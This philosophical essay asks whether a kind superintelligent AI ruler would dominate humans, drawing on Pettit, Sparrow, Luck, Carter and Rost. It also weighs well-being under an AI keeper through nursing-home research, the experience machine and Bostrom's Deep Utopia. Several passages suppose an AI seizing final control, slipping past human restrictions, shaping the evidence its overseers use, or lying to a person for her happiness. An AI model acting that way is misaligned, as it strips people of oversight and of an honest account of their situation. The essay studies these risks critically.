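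Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get the basics, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because markets stop producing what humans need. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

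Relative disempowerment would leave people in a position like that of Jones's dog, but possibly without an owner who was fond of them. Each AI might do what its user asked while the economy gradually stopped meeting human needs. Training every AI to care about its user would therefore not be enough. Generous welfare payments would not be enough either, because the people living on them would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

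Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out how people would respond. In such scenarios, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have argued over new technologies, organised against them and sometimes changed their course. Jedlička expects major conflict over AI, perhaps before the most powerful systems arrive, because people react to what they think is coming.

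There is already some evidence for Jedlička's objection that people will resist. Hinton, for example, has joined a call to ban the development of superintelligence. The objection is strongest, though, while people still have something to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues do not deny that people will want to resist, but they argue that resistance becomes harder as workers, voters and soldiers become less necessary, so a revolt that could succeed early might fail twenty years later. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that people will inevitably lose power, and also a reason not to delay resistance.

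### What AI companies say about control

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now says it does not want humans to end up in this position. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki, its chief executive and chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous". They want people's long-term role to include deciding what is worth doing. They also called for an international organisation that could help slow AI development when necessary. Only days earlier, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had called for the option to pause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

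In November, Sam Altman told the *New York Times* that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea". On 30 November they published OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future.

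Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. They argue that without shared rules, a cautious company would fall behind its competitors.

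OpenAI's reasoning also applies to a benevolent keeper. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes its warning that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI therefore does not treat good intentions in the AI as enough. Whether a kind AI ruler would leave people free is a separate question.

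OpenAI suggests measuring a model's capability by its perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictors have lower scores. Perplexity is convenient, but it does not measure power, because two copies of a model would have the same perplexity even if one wrote poems and the other ran an electricity grid.

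Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the proposal's first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI also leaves itself some room in *Our principles*, where it says it can imagine periods when it would have to trade off some empowerment. In June, Altman and Pachocki set a goal of building an automated AI researcher, with AI systems possibly doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They say such systems must remain steerable and accountable to people, but people would have to understand this kind of work to stay in charge.

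A limit on how far AI may exceed human ability would help most against a sudden takeover by an AI much smarter than people. It would help less against a gradual one, because a company can stop needing human workers once AI is slightly better than they are, or equally good and cheaper.

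## Whether a kind AI ruler would leave humans free

Suppose an AI has final control over people and treats them very well. It lets them live where they like, choose their work and criticise the AI in public, and it never stops them from doing anything they want. Sparrow argues that these people would still be slaves. The argument uses the theory of the philosopher Philip Pettit, who rejects the idea that people are free whenever nobody interferes with them.

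### The kind master and the loose rein

In a 1958 essay, Isaiah Berlin called the absence of interference "negative" liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) notes the awkward consequence that a slave can have a good deal of liberty if her owner is benevolent. Pettit belongs to a republican tradition, named after the Roman republic, that refuses to call such a slave free. In an interview with Persuasion, he described the Romans' image of a slave whose master is kind, lets him do almost anything, and is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The Romans still thought the slave unfree, simply because he had a master.

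Pettit makes the same point with a horse. Its rider leaves the reins loose and lets it go wherever it pleases, but the horse is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

In the definition Pettit gave in 1997, one party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with the other,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference would affect some of the choices open to the other.

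The first condition requires only the ability to interfere, so a master who never interferes still dominates his slave. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can choose it at will and nothing forces that party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A husband who hides his wife's car keys because he thinks driving is bad for her nerves may be trying to serve her interests, but he is relying on his own opinion of them. As for the third condition, Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) describes a choice as a set of options that exclude one another, cover all the possibilities and are up to the person choosing. Pettit starts with particular choices like these to explain what it is to dominate a person.

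The second condition also means that interference does not always make people unfree. *Republicanism and Political Theory*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that on Pettit's view a state can tax people, and even imprison them, without dominating them, as long as its actions serve interests they openly share. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, describes this kind of freedom as both more and less than the absence of interference.

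A dog that is allowed to go anywhere in the house is in the same position as the horse. Healey and Pepper's complaints about owners' power do not depend on Pettit's theory, but Sparrow's argument about AI does.

### Three versions of a friendly AI

Sparrow considers three kinds of friendly superintelligence, each more reassuring than the last, and argues that all of them would be our masters.

A kind AI ruler would interfere in people's lives only when this is in their interests. Sparrow argues that it would still be a dictator, even though this limit might seem to make its power non-arbitrary. Freedom has to be resilient, meaning it must not disappear as soon as a stronger party decides it should. If the AI closes a mountain to climbers because too many of them die there, it may be right about the deaths, but the climbers are free only if they can challenge the decision and have a real prospect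 of getting the mountain reopened. Pettit calls this contestation, and without it people have to accept the AI's view of what is good for them.

The second AI asks people what they want, listens to their debates and then carries out their decisions, much as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, since people can obviously use AI as a tool for their own goals. But he says that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". He means that a government must justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and that if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, ultimately by overthrowing it.

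This is why Sparrow thinks contestation has to include the power to remove the ruler. People could set up a court to review the AI's decisions, and the AI might obey every ruling. But if nobody could remove the AI, it would be obeying only because it chose to, and the court's rulings would in effect be advice. Most people who worry about superintelligence assume that it could defeat human attempts to limit its power. If they are right, consultation cannot make people free.

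The third AI is guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks the AI would dominate people, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. To leave people free, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to.

An AI that will never want to harm people differs very little from one that cannot want to, and the two would behave identically. Sparrow is also unsure whether a machine that cannot want to harm people would count as a genuine agent, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He adds that fixing an AI's motives is dangerous, because its idea of human interests might come to differ from people's own. This last worry is the most serious. If people in 1800 had built a machine that could never depart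 from their view of what was good for women, few people today would consider its fixed motives a safeguard.

### Looking a ruler in the eye

Pettit also offers a rough practical check, which he calls the eyeball test. In a free society, people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, even if one is rich and the other poor, because neither is at the other's mercy. Sparrow thinks nobody could have this relationship with a superintelligence. People would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please the humans who feed them. They would also find it harder to make plans if they kept wondering how it would react. Sparrow says many women and employees already know what it is like to live or work with someone who can make trouble for them on a whim.

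The test shows how a ruler's power can change people's lives even if the ruler never uses it. A playwright might cut a scene in case the AI objects, when it would have been happy to let her stage it. Someone who counted only acts of interference would miss this loss.

The test can miss domination, though. As Sparrow acknowledges, it relies on people having an accurate sense of their own position. People who flatter a ruler and watch its moods are probably under its power, but people who feel at ease may be too. The Roman slave with the gullible master was presumably not afraid of him. A charming AI, or one that ruled unnoticed, might make people just as comfortable.

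Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom gives people strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence. He allows that there could be circumstances in which they should agree to become an AI's pets, but says they should see that prospect as a threat and not a promise.

### The same argument applied to God

Luck thinks this argument proves too much. Slightly simplified, his reconstruction of it runs:

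1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God. By God he means any being with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI, not necessarily the God of a particular religion. This God may never have intervened in the world, but must be able to.

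Everything Sparrow says about the AI seems to apply to God. God's goodness does not answer the objection, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. God might consult people before sending a flood, but they could not depose him if they disagreed, and no one could look him in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow's argument works, people should hope that God does not exist.

The parallel also weakens Sparrow's doubt about whether an AI with built-in limits would be a genuine agent. A perfectly good God cannot want to do evil, but few people conclude that he is not an agent. Luck adds that you probably cannot want to torture a child for fun, and this does not make you any less of an agent.

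Many people want a good God to exist, including some who don't believe in one. Luck calls them pro-theists, and they have to reject one of the premises of his argument. Someone who would be glad to learn that the universe has no ruler doesn't have to reject any of them.

Luck also points to Pettit's remark that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he describes. Luck suggests that Pettit's intuitions may therefore conflict with Sparrow's. This is weak evidence, as Luck partly concedes, because Pettit may only have been emphasising how badly humans handle power. A republic whose citizens all have god-like minds is also very different from one god ruling over everybody else.

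### Optimal freedom

Luck himself would give up the first premise, at least in its simple form. In the last part of his paper, he compares two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity develop technologies that make people rich and decadent. People come to fear for their luxuries, so they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has or is close to building a superintelligence. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests when it is right to do so, and it stops the attack.

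The second future is clearly better, even though only the second AI dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want to be optimally free, not as free as possible. This means having as much freedom as they can while something can still interfere with them for the right reasons. A good dominator would weigh each interference against the freedom it would take away. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

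Luck supports this with Anca Gheaus's work on parents. Gheaus argues that children need care and intimacy, and that nobody could provide these without some power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. Parents should therefore dominate their children as little as they can, but they cannot avoid it altogether. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults are like children.

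The story of the two futures shows that freedom can be worth giving up for something more important, but not that the loss no longer matters. A patient whose gangrenous leg is amputated is better off, but she has still lost a leg. Nothing in the story supports Luck's stronger claim that if a friendly superintelligence turned out to be bad, this would not be because it reduced our freedom, provided that it was the right kind of agent.

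The story also justifies using power only to stop one group from slaughtering another. An AI strong enough to prevent an interstellar war could also decide what everyone ate for breakfast, and people would have to trust it not to. Luck admits he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator.

### What each side can give up

Sparrow could answer the argument about God in several ways. One is to keep all his premises and accept that people should not want God to exist. This is consistent, but it would lose him many religious readers.

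Sparrow could also look for a relevant difference between God and an AI. One is that God is good by nature, whereas an AI built by a company might turn out badly. But if he relied on that risk, he would concede that a ruler whose goodness was certain would be acceptable, and he denies that benevolence is enough. A better difference is that nobody decides whether God exists, but some people will decide whether to build a superintelligence. If they build one, they will be choosing a master for everyone else. That gives the rest of humanity a complaint against the builders, though it does not show that living under an AI would be worse than living under God.

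Sparrow's easiest option is to qualify the first premise by saying that freedom is very important but that other things can outweigh it. His conclusion would then be that people have a strong reason not to build a superintelligence, which is close to what he already says. Luck could accept this too if he dropped the claim that the right kind of domination takes away nothing that matters. They would still disagree about how much freedom people should be willing to give up, and for what.

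Someone could also reject the second premise by denying that a dominated person is always less free. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have defended a view of freedom that implies this.

### Freedom as a matter of probability

Carter and Kramer think negative liberty, properly understood, already explains what is wrong with most masters. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007), Carter measures a person's overall freedom by counting the combinations of actions open to them. A bandit who says "your money or your life" lets his victim keep either one, but not both. Likewise, a slave who can go to market only if she flatters her master cannot both go to market and keep her dignity.

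Carter also weights each combination by the probability that someone would prevent it. He says it would be very odd to call two people equally free if one has a 99% chance of being stopped and the other has only a 1% chance.

A small example shows how this differs from Pettit's account. A slave wants to go to market on Monday and on Tuesday. She has three possibilities to count: going on Monday, going on Tuesday, and going on both days. If the master would stop any given trip with probability p, and decides about each day separately, a simplified version of Carter's measure gives her a score of

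(1 − p) + (1 − p) + (1 − p)²

The highest possible score is 3, for someone whom nobody would ever stop.

| Chance that the master stops a trip | Score out of 3 | Share of full freedom | Verdict if freedom is non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 100% | Unfree |
| 0.01 | 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9601 | 98.7% | Unfree |
| 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 41.7% | Unfree |

Pettit considers the slave unfree in all three cases because the master can stop her whenever he likes. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, but thinks the degree depends on how much power the master has, not on how likely he is to use it.

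The probability in the table is the chance that the master would stop the slave if she tried to go. A slave who has learned never to ask may go for years without interference, but she still scores badly if the master would have said no. Carter and Shnayderman argue more generally that liberals, as well as republicans, care about many interferences that never happen. Sparrow is therefore a little unfair when he says that negative liberty requires only that no one prevents us from doing what we want. Carter can explain what is wrong with the life of a slave who avoids trouble by guessing her master's wishes.

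The two accounts differ most sharply in the first row. The probability might be zero because the master is devoted to the slave and would never stop her, or because the law has freed her and he no longer can. Carter's measure gives her the highest score in both cases, while Pettit would say she is free only in the second. Sparrow's third AI, which is guaranteed never to want to harm anyone, is like the devoted master.

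### Whether a tiny risk can make people unfree

Goldwater explains that for Pettit a slave is unfree by definition, whereas for Carter and Kramer slaves are usually unfree because masters usually interfere. Many people will feel that Carter and Kramer's view misses something about the slave of the devoted master. Carter could reply that the slave lacks other important things, such as legal rights and equal standing, and that lacking them is bad enough without calling her unfree.

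Pettit's account has its own difficulty. If the mere possibility of interference takes away people's freedom, nobody is free, because a stranger could always stab you in the street. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how republicans have responded. One suggestion is that you are free as long as nobody can stab you with impunity. But some murderers escape punishment, and it is hard to say how many would have to be caught before everyone else counted as free. Another problem is that a large enough group could overpower anyone by working together. Pettit and Frank Lovett reply that a group dominates someone only if its members know of one another's intentions and have an obvious way to act together.

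Sean Ingham and Lovett propose a different test, which asks whether anything important would change if everyone learned that a powerful person had no wish to interfere. In a patriarchal society, employers would be more willing to offer a woman a job if they learned that her husband was kind. In a society where people already expect husbands to leave their wives alone, the news would change nothing. By this test, the wife is dominated in the first society and free in the second. Critics object that this makes freedom depend on probability again, since people can ignore a danger only when it is unlikely enough.

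These problems matter less for an AI in complete control. Nobody could punish it, and a single AI would not need to organise a group. If people who were unsure of its intentions learned that it was certain to leave them alone, they would change their plans and investments. It would therefore dominate them on any of these tests. The hard case is an AI that everyone already trusted completely. Learning that it would leave them alone would then change nothing, and on Ingham and Lovett's test people might be free even though the AI could do whatever it liked with them, so Sparrow would have to reject that test.

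Carter's approach is less favourable to a kind AI than it first appears, because small risks add up. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that the AI will stop leaving people alone, the chance that it will do so within a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, and within a thousand years about 63%. People could not work out the yearly risk by watching the AI behave well for a few decades, and the AI might be better than they were at influencing the evidence. Someone who agrees with Carter about freedom may therefore have almost as much reason as Sparrow to refuse a kind AI ruler. In practice, the two accounts disagree only about an AI that people could rightly trust almost completely.

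### A ruler that people are allowed to dismiss

Sparrow's AI has unlimited power, whereas Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an AI with a single constitutional task, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. This AI at least tries to do its task properly. Human institutions run everything else. They have the legal right to overrule, suspend or dissolve the AI, and they must renew its authority at regular intervals.

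This arrangement seems to give people the power of removal that Sparrow demands. Rost argues that an AI far more intelligent than people would still dominate them, because a right to overrule it is worth little if they can't use it in practice. The AI might be able to get around any restriction. People might also be unable to tell reliably when to overrule it, since it could influence the measures they used to judge its work.

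Rost compares the AI with a central bank, whose staff know much more about monetary policy than most legislators do. The legislators still have some control, because they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. A difference in expertise therefore does not always lead to domination. The case of Cincinnatus is less reassuring. The Roman Senate made him dictator during a military crisis in 458 BC, and he resigned after sixteen days. He gave up power voluntarily, but the people around him expected him to and could punish him if he did not, whereas a superintelligence might have nothing to fear from anyone.

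Even a well-behaved AI could gradually end up doing more than its original task. If it did the job better than any human institution, legislatures would have good reason to give it another, and then another. Each vote would be democratic, but people would have less and less to decide.

Rost concludes that Pettit's theory needs more work before it can be applied to AI rulers, because it assumes that rulers and citizens have roughly comparable minds. Pettit never had to say what it would mean to contest the decisions of a ruler whose reasoning nobody could follow. Rost suggests limiting AI to tasks whose results people can judge, or having several AIs check one another. The second idea would protect people from any one AI, but a republican would say that people who controlled none of the AIs had several masters instead of one.

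An AI would need a way to turn its intelligence into power before it could dominate people, though Rost sometimes treats the gap in ability as if it were itself the source of domination. A dog's owner dominates it by controlling its food and when it goes out, and would still do so if the dog were cleverer than the owner. Similarly, a brilliant AI would not be anyone's master if people could reliably switch it off and could tell when they needed to. Both Sparrow and Rost assume this would be very difficult with a superintelligence, and nobody has yet shown how to do it.

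## What a well-kept human life would lack

Ruth, a hypothetical woman of forty, lives under an AI that is devoted to her and has final control over her life. She can expect to reach 150 in good health. She has a husband, old friends, a house by the sea and a piano. The AI will never tire of her or hand her over to anyone else. It tells her the truth and lets her arrange her own days. But it decides whether she has children, how far she may travel and which medical treatment she gets, even if she objects. It settles every important question about humanity's future, and nobody can dismiss it.

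Ruth is far better off than almost any pet, and in many ways better off than most people alive today. Sparrow would call her a slave, because the AI could interfere with her at any time. But her life might still be as good for her as a free one, depending on what makes a life go well.

### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for someone, not just useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard kinds of theory.

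According to hedonism, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. If Ruth's years average 6 on a scale of pleasantness, her 150 years add up to 900, while a free life of 80 years averaging 5 adds up to only 400. For a hedonist, Ruth has lost nothing unless the loss makes her life less pleasant, so the AI's power is bad for her only if it frightens, bores or frustrates her.

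By the same arithmetic, however, an oyster that lived long enough would have a better life than Ruth. If its faint pleasure rated 0.01 a year, it would overtake her after 90,000 years. Yet many people say they would choose a human life over an oyster's, no matter how long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures, such as reading Shakespeare, are of a more valuable kind than others. Ruth has a piano and plenty of time to read, so there is little wrong with her life on Mill's version of hedonism either.

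Desire theories say that a person's life goes well to the extent that it fulfils their desires. The simplest version counts whatever someone wants at the moment. To show the problem with this, Derek Parfit imagined a free, addictive drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning. Taking it would fulfil a desire every day for life, but hardly anyone would think it made the life better. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole. On that view, Ruth's wish for a child counts for much more than her wish for a second biscuit, and she is badly off if the AI refuses her a child.

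According to objective list theories, certain things, commonly including friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Some philosophers add autonomy, which the encyclopedia describes as "the informed and reflective living of one's own life for oneself". Ruth lacks at least part of that even if she never thinks about it. Critics find such theories elitist because a philosopher could use them to tell a happy woman that her life is missing something. A compromise is that the things on the list are good for people only if they also want or enjoy them.

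### Control over one's own life

A hedonist has to ask whether losing control makes people unhappy. The experiments on dogs suggest it can. The closest human evidence comes from nursing homes, where staff provide food, shelter and medical care and also decide much of what happens each day.

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin thought that nursing-home residents were frail partly because they had almost no decisions to make. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they tested this at a home in Connecticut. They selected two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a treatment to each. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves. Each had a plant to look after and, according to *Flipping Patients and Frames*, could make decisions such as how to arrange their furniture. On the other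 floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and the staff watered the plants.

Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility were more alert and active. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* reports that their average happiness rating rose from 6.31 to 6.65, while the rating on the other floor fell from 5.99 to 5.84. These figures cover only 45 people, about half of those in the experiment.

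The study became famous for what Rodin and Langer reported a year later. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents with more responsibility had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 others (30%). Hall explains in *Hotels and houseplants* that the original paper also got its statistics wrong. It gave a z-score of 3.14, meaning chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 studies. A correction lowered the score to 1.73, or about once in 12. Hall found that the paper has more than 900 citations and the correction possibly as few as three.

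Hall concludes that responsibility had no effect on deaths, but a study with only 20 deaths could easily miss a real effect. A more serious weakness is that Langer and Rodin assigned treatments to whole floors, not individual people, and one floor may have had kinder nurses or more sunlight. Stuart McKelvie defended the study in an email discussion among psychology teachers, *Psych science.?* (2014), writing that he had reread both papers and found no serious errors. He noted that the raters did not know which group a resident was in, but he was unsure whether anyone had replicated the results.

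Richard Schulz (1976) individually assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups, and students visited three of the groups over about two months. Residents in the first group chose when the visits took place and how long they lasted. Those in the second knew the times in advance but could not change them. The third group received visits at random times, and the fourth received none. The first two groups ended up healthier and more active than the others but did not clearly differ from each other. Knowing when a visitor would come seemed to help as much as choosing the time, though groups of ten are too small to rule out a moderate added benefit from control.

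Schulz and Hanusa (1978) checked on the same people two to three and a half years after the visits ended. The two groups that had benefited had declined sharply, while the others had stayed about the same. A keeper that gave people something to look forward to and then took it away might harm them more than one that never offered it.

Larger studies have followed people without changing how they live. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* found that people who felt more in control of their lives were less likely to die over the next 12 years. Illness probably explains part of this link, since it can make people feel less in control. *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* found no such link among very old people and suggests that accepting one's limits may help at that age.

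Small choices probably make dependent people happier, but the evidence that they lengthen life is weak. Either way, a kind AI could easily offer them. It could tell Ruth its plans in advance, let her arrange the furniture and give her a garden. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to treat people who are kept than about whether anyone should keep them.

Someone who values autonomy for its own sake would say Ruth still lacks it. Many nursing-home residents seem to value it that way too. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, a review, found that residents wanted to make their own decisions about food, sleep, clothes, visitors and money. They saw this as a sign of respect and of their value as human beings. Ruth can make the same decisions, but only as long as the AI lets her.

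### Achievement and being needed

Ruth does not need to work, and nothing she does makes much difference to the world. That may be a loss, but an AI ruler is not necessarily to blame for it. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world where people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well, but human labour still becomes obsolete. Comparing Ruth's world with Bostrom's helps to separate what people lose by being ruled from what they lose by no longer being useful.

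Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy means nobody needs a job. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure that taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy means nobody has a practical reason to make any effort. Tiny robots could exercise Ruth's muscles while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain so that she woke up able to play a sonata she had never practised.

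Bostrom suggests that AI could design tasks that stretch people's abilities, which he calls artificial purpose. People already enjoy challenges that serve no practical need. Millions still play chess, for example, though computers have been better than the world champion since the 1990s. But some people want their efforts to matter outside a game. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world. Bostrom accepts that life in his utopia would fall short of this, but he thinks loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton would have liked a fuller defence of that view and an account of how much pleasure it takes to make up for missing meaning.

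Readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* discussed whether people could stay useful by trading with AI. One argued that a country can gain from trade even with a country that is worse at producing everything, so a superintelligence could gain from trading with people. Another replied with an example in which an AI can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a person can make one of either. Together they could make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if the resources that keep the person alive could instead run a second AI, the two AIs could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Trade would keep people useful only if the resources they consume had no better use.

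People need one another for more than work, though. A widower who wants a visit from his oldest friend does not want a more skilful visitor instead. Ruth can be needed in this way, and so can people in Bostrom's utopia.

An AI ruler would take away some achievements that a free utopia would allow. If Ruth wanted to sail round the world alone, a protective AI might forbid it or secretly send a rescue boat after her. In Bostrom's utopia she could take the risk. Most of her other losses of achievement come from living among machines that do everything better, so she would suffer them without a ruler too.

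### Knowing the truth

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument against hedonism by imagining a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone using it would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels.

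Surveys have confirmed that most people would refuse to connect to Nozick's experience machine. When Dan Weijers put the case to 79 people, only 16% said they would connect. But some of those who refused gave reasons that the thought experiment was meant to exclude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of them ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to their families.

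De Brigard (2010) reversed Nozick's question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. When reality meant life in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine, which proves little because prison is unpleasant. But half still chose to stay when reality meant life as a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever one already has. If he is right, Nozick's readers may refuse the machine mainly because they are used to the lives they have.

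*Experience machine experiments* also mentions Basil Smith's explanation that people may stay in the machine because they do not want to lose their existing relationships. That is hardly irrational, since a man who learns that his marriage took place inside a machine may still love his wife.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences had been in the machine. Of 82 people, about 55% said the machine would be better for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that people could value reality and still think a great deal of extra pleasure was worth more. Rowland changed the story so Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. Rowland did not offer the answer a hedonist would give, that it made no difference,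 but did ask people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 gave an explanation of that kind.

Together, these surveys suggest that most people value living in reality but would give it up for a large enough gain in happiness. Ruth does not have to make that trade, because her AI is honest with her. A less honest keeper might tell her that thousands of people loved her poems when nobody had read them. It could defend the lie by saying it made her happy and did no harm she could notice. Most of Rowland's respondents would probably still think she had lost something.

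De Brigard's reversal also bears on whether people should want to live as Ruth does. People who are free today are in the position of Nozick's readers, and may dislike her life partly because it isn't theirs. Ruth's grandchildren would be in the position of De Brigard's students, and might refuse an offer of independence partly because they had never known it. So neither group's first reaction is a very good guide.

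### Children and adulthood

If the AI refuses to let Ruth have a child, it may frustrate one of the strongest desires in her life. Bostrom's utopia need not do this to anyone, though it too would have to share out its resources if the population kept growing.

Many people live well without children, as a defender of the AI could point out, but most of the evidence comes from people who chose childlessness or came to accept it. Gameiro and colleagues (2014) surveyed more than 7,000 Dutch women 11 to 17 years after fertility treatment. Women who still wished for a child were up to 2.8 times as likely to have serious mental health problems as women who no longer did. Poor mental health may also make it harder to let go of the wish, so the study cannot show which came first.

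If the wish causes Ruth's suffering, a keeper that cared only about her happiness would have reason to remove the wish instead of granting it, much as neutering removes a dog's desire to mate. Whether she would then have lost anything depends, as with the dog, on whether raising young is good in itself.

Ruth will also never reach the kind of adulthood most people expect. At 18, a British woman can refuse an operation, sign a lease or marry someone her parents dislike. Their power over her is supposed to end by then, but the AI's power over Ruth will last all her life.

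Adults keep the right to run their own lives even when someone else would run them better. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person may make a decision, even an unwise one, if she can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up and communicate her choice. A surgeon may know far more than she does but still needs her consent to operate. The AI might answer that a forty-year-old is as incapable as a toddler next to a superintelligence, but building a cleverer machine would not make her any less able to meet the Act's test.

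This reply has a limit, because capacity depends on the decision, and a world run by superintelligences might involve choices that no human could understand. If Ruth had to approve changes to a planet's power supply, she might need someone to decide for her, but she would not need anyone to decide whether she should marry.

### A share in humanity's future

Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* is about the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run its ships and cities. Its people live for around four hundred years in perfect health, and glands in their brains release pleasant drugs on command. One commenter compared these people to house pets. Banks wrote that the only desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless". It therefore sends agents to help less advanced civilisations.

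Yudkowsky does not think good works can give people in the Culture a purpose, because the Minds could do the work faster and better, and because the work of relieving suffering ends once nobody is suffering. If the Culture's way of life is not worth living for its own sake, helping others will not make it worth living.

Yudkowsky's main objection to the Minds is that they take over as the main characters in the story of intelligent life. Other readers had complained that the Minds manipulate people, but he would object even if they never did. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who defeats the White Witch with the help of four children but could have done it without them. He suggests that people would prefer to have the Culture's health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around, if they could. He would like humans to become more intelligent themselves, at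 a pace that suits them, and then decide what kind of galaxy to create. This is partly why he thinks the first superintelligence should not be conscious.

One of his readers pointed out that, out of billions of people, somebody would want to become a Mind immediately and would then overshadow everyone else. Preventing this would mean limiting some people's intelligence to protect others' pride. Another reader thought the Culture needed its Minds to protect it from humans who wanted power. Banks told an interviewer that he would love to live in the Culture.

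It is also hard to say how much Ruth personally has lost, since hardly anyone today has a noticeable influence on the future of humanity. A single vote almost never decides a national election either, but people who lost the right to vote would still have good reason to object, because together they would have lost all their influence over the result. The same could be said of Ruth and everyone else under the AI. This loss may therefore be easier to see as a loss to humanity than as damage to any one life, unless the person cares about it a great deal.

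People would lose much more under an AI ruler than with an obedient AI. Bostrom imagines an AI that "does exactly what we ask it to do", in the words of a review quoted in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*. People in that world might feel overshadowed, as Yudkowsky fears, but they would still choose what to ask for.

### Which of these losses a dog shares

Most philosophers who have considered the question think that a single theory of well-being applies to every creature whose life can go well or badly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Others think humans and animals need different theories. Even a single theory can give different results for Ruth and for a dog, because they are capable of different things.

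| Possible loss | Does a dog suffer it? | Would a free world without necessary work bring it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Control over one's own life | Partly | No |
| Achievement and being needed | Partly | Mostly |
| The truth about one's situation | Hardly | No |
| Children on one's own terms | Partly | Not necessarily |
| An adulthood without a guardian | Partly | No |
| A share in humanity's future | No | Partly |

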